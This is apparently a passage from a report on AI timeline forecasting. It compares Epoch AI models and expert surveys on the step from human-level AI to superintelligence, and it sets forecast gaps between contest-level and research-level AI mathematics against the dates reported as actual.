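With a set to 1/4, the formula comes close to the figures that Epoch AI gives for the model. It reaches 10% in 2059, compared with 2060 in the model, and both give 8% by 2050. The formula reaches 50% only when t is 16 times 75, or 1,200 years, which is the year 3145. Epoch AI lists the model's median as later than 3000.

That date depends much more on the assumed distribution than on the history of AI. Setting a to 1 with the same discoveries would move the median to 2095. The straight line is also doubtful because, as Epoch AI points out, insights could slow down if researchers found the easy ones first, or speed up as more people and money enter the field. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five models, they gave this one 3% and Cotra's biological anchors 50%.

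Another model in the review estimates the gap between major economic transitions. It measures the gap in doublings of the economy instead of years, so the next transition comes sooner if growth is faster. The model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2050, with a median after 2100. The estimate is based on very few past transitions, and the modeler also has to guess whether AI will cause the next one.

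### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Surveys have also asked how soon AI would go from human-level to far better than people. Müller and Bostrom asked for the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. Grace and colleagues asked about AI vastly better than humans at all professions, over the same periods. The table gives the median answers.

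| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2012 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 5% | 50% |
| All four groups | 10% | 75% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The AGI researchers' answers did much to raise Müller and Bostrom's overall figure to 75%. The survey's two more technical groups gave answers close to those of the ESPAI respondents. A straight line between the two 2023 ESPAI points reaches 50% after about 24 years, so the typical researcher expected a slow step by Bostrom's definition.

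Grace and colleagues described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median ESPAI respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents also gave a median 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 60% for vastly superhuman AI. Some apparently thought that large numbers of roughly human-level machines could transform technology.

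The AI Futures Project expects a far shorter gap. In February 2026, Lifland's median time from the full automation of coding to superintelligence was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one year. Coding is only part of what HLMI would have to do, so this gap covers more progress than the one in the survey, yet they expected it to take less than a tenth as long. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

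Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up its own development enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In one simple model that Lifland and colleagues cite, superintelligence is about a year away, but only if better software can keep progress accelerating without more hardware. Skeptics mainly doubt that it can.

AI might reach superintelligence without improving itself. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists self-improvement as one of four routes, alongside larger models and more data, new paradigms, and better coordination between AI agents. A June 2026 report from Genewein's employer, Google DeepMind, considers what would happen if AI never got beyond human level but its developers could run more copies. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), 1,000 copies growing tenfold a year would become 100 million in five years, and together they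 would count as superintelligent. If the number only tripled each year, reaching 100 million would take about ten and a half years. More copies might not be enough, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Nobody can score these forecasts before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, and the games AI has mastered are poor guides because the gaps between advances varied so widely. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after beating the European champion, but chess programs took 29 years to get from below master level to beating Kasparov.

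### Expected and actual gaps in mathematics

Mathematics is a better test because forecasters gave dates for both contest problems and research, and AI has now succeeded at both. The table shows the gap between the two median dates. The 2022 dates come from respondents who gave years.

| Forecast | Contest level | Research level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2050 (Putnam) | 2059 (publishable theorems) | 9 years |
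| ESPAI 2022 | 2027 (Putnam) | 2037 (publishable theorems) | 10 years |
| ESPAI 2023 | By 2033 (Putnam) | About 2050 (famous open problem) | At least 17 years |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | December 2025 (Olympiad gold) | December 2033 (Millennium problem) | 8 years |
| Actual dates | July 2025 (Olympiad gold) | September 2026 (Millennium problem) | 14 months |

The actual gap was less than a tenth of the gap forecast in the 2023 survey. It was about ten months if measured from DeepSeek's Putnam result in November 2025 instead of the Olympiad. The 2023 respondents' forecasts were at most eight years too late for contests but 24 years too late for a famous open problem, so most of their error was in the gap. Metaculus users were nearly right about the Olympiad but still expected a gap of eight years, part of which was for the peer review that their question on the Millennium problems required.

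The difference between two median dates isn't necessarily the gap that anyone expected, though. Suppose a researcher, Nina, considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Years to contest level | Years to a famous open problem | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| C | 30 | 32 | 2 |

Her median dates are eight and 32 years away, 24 years apart, but her median gap is only two years. Some ESPAI respondents may have thought like this, expecting a long wait for the right idea and then rapid progress. The organizers could find out only by asking directly how long one milestone would take to follow the other, as they did for HLMI and superintelligence. The comments from LEAP panelists suggest that many people did expect a long gap, since the skeptics argued that Olympiad problems and research were different kinds of work.

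A forecaster who expected a gap of 17 years could have been unlucky. If such gaps varied at random around an average of 17 years, with the same small chance of ending in any month, about one in 15 would last 14 months or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis 11 weeks later makes bad luck only slightly less convincing as an explanation, because the same improvements in AI probably contributed to both results.

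Mathematics is also an unusually favorable field for AI. A computer can check a proof within hours, so AI companies can train models on problems with definite answers and set thousands of agents to work on one question. A new drug, by contrast, has to go through clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI designs it.

A short gap between advances in mathematics doesn't help predict the order of advances in robotics. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry six years before one could outrun the best humans, but the running robot came first.

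A fairer test would use pairs of milestones from several fields, chosen before either milestone was reached. The 2023 survey already contains some such pairs for AI research. Respondents expected AI to be able to fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028, replicate a published machine learning study sometime after 2033, and write a publishable paper later still.
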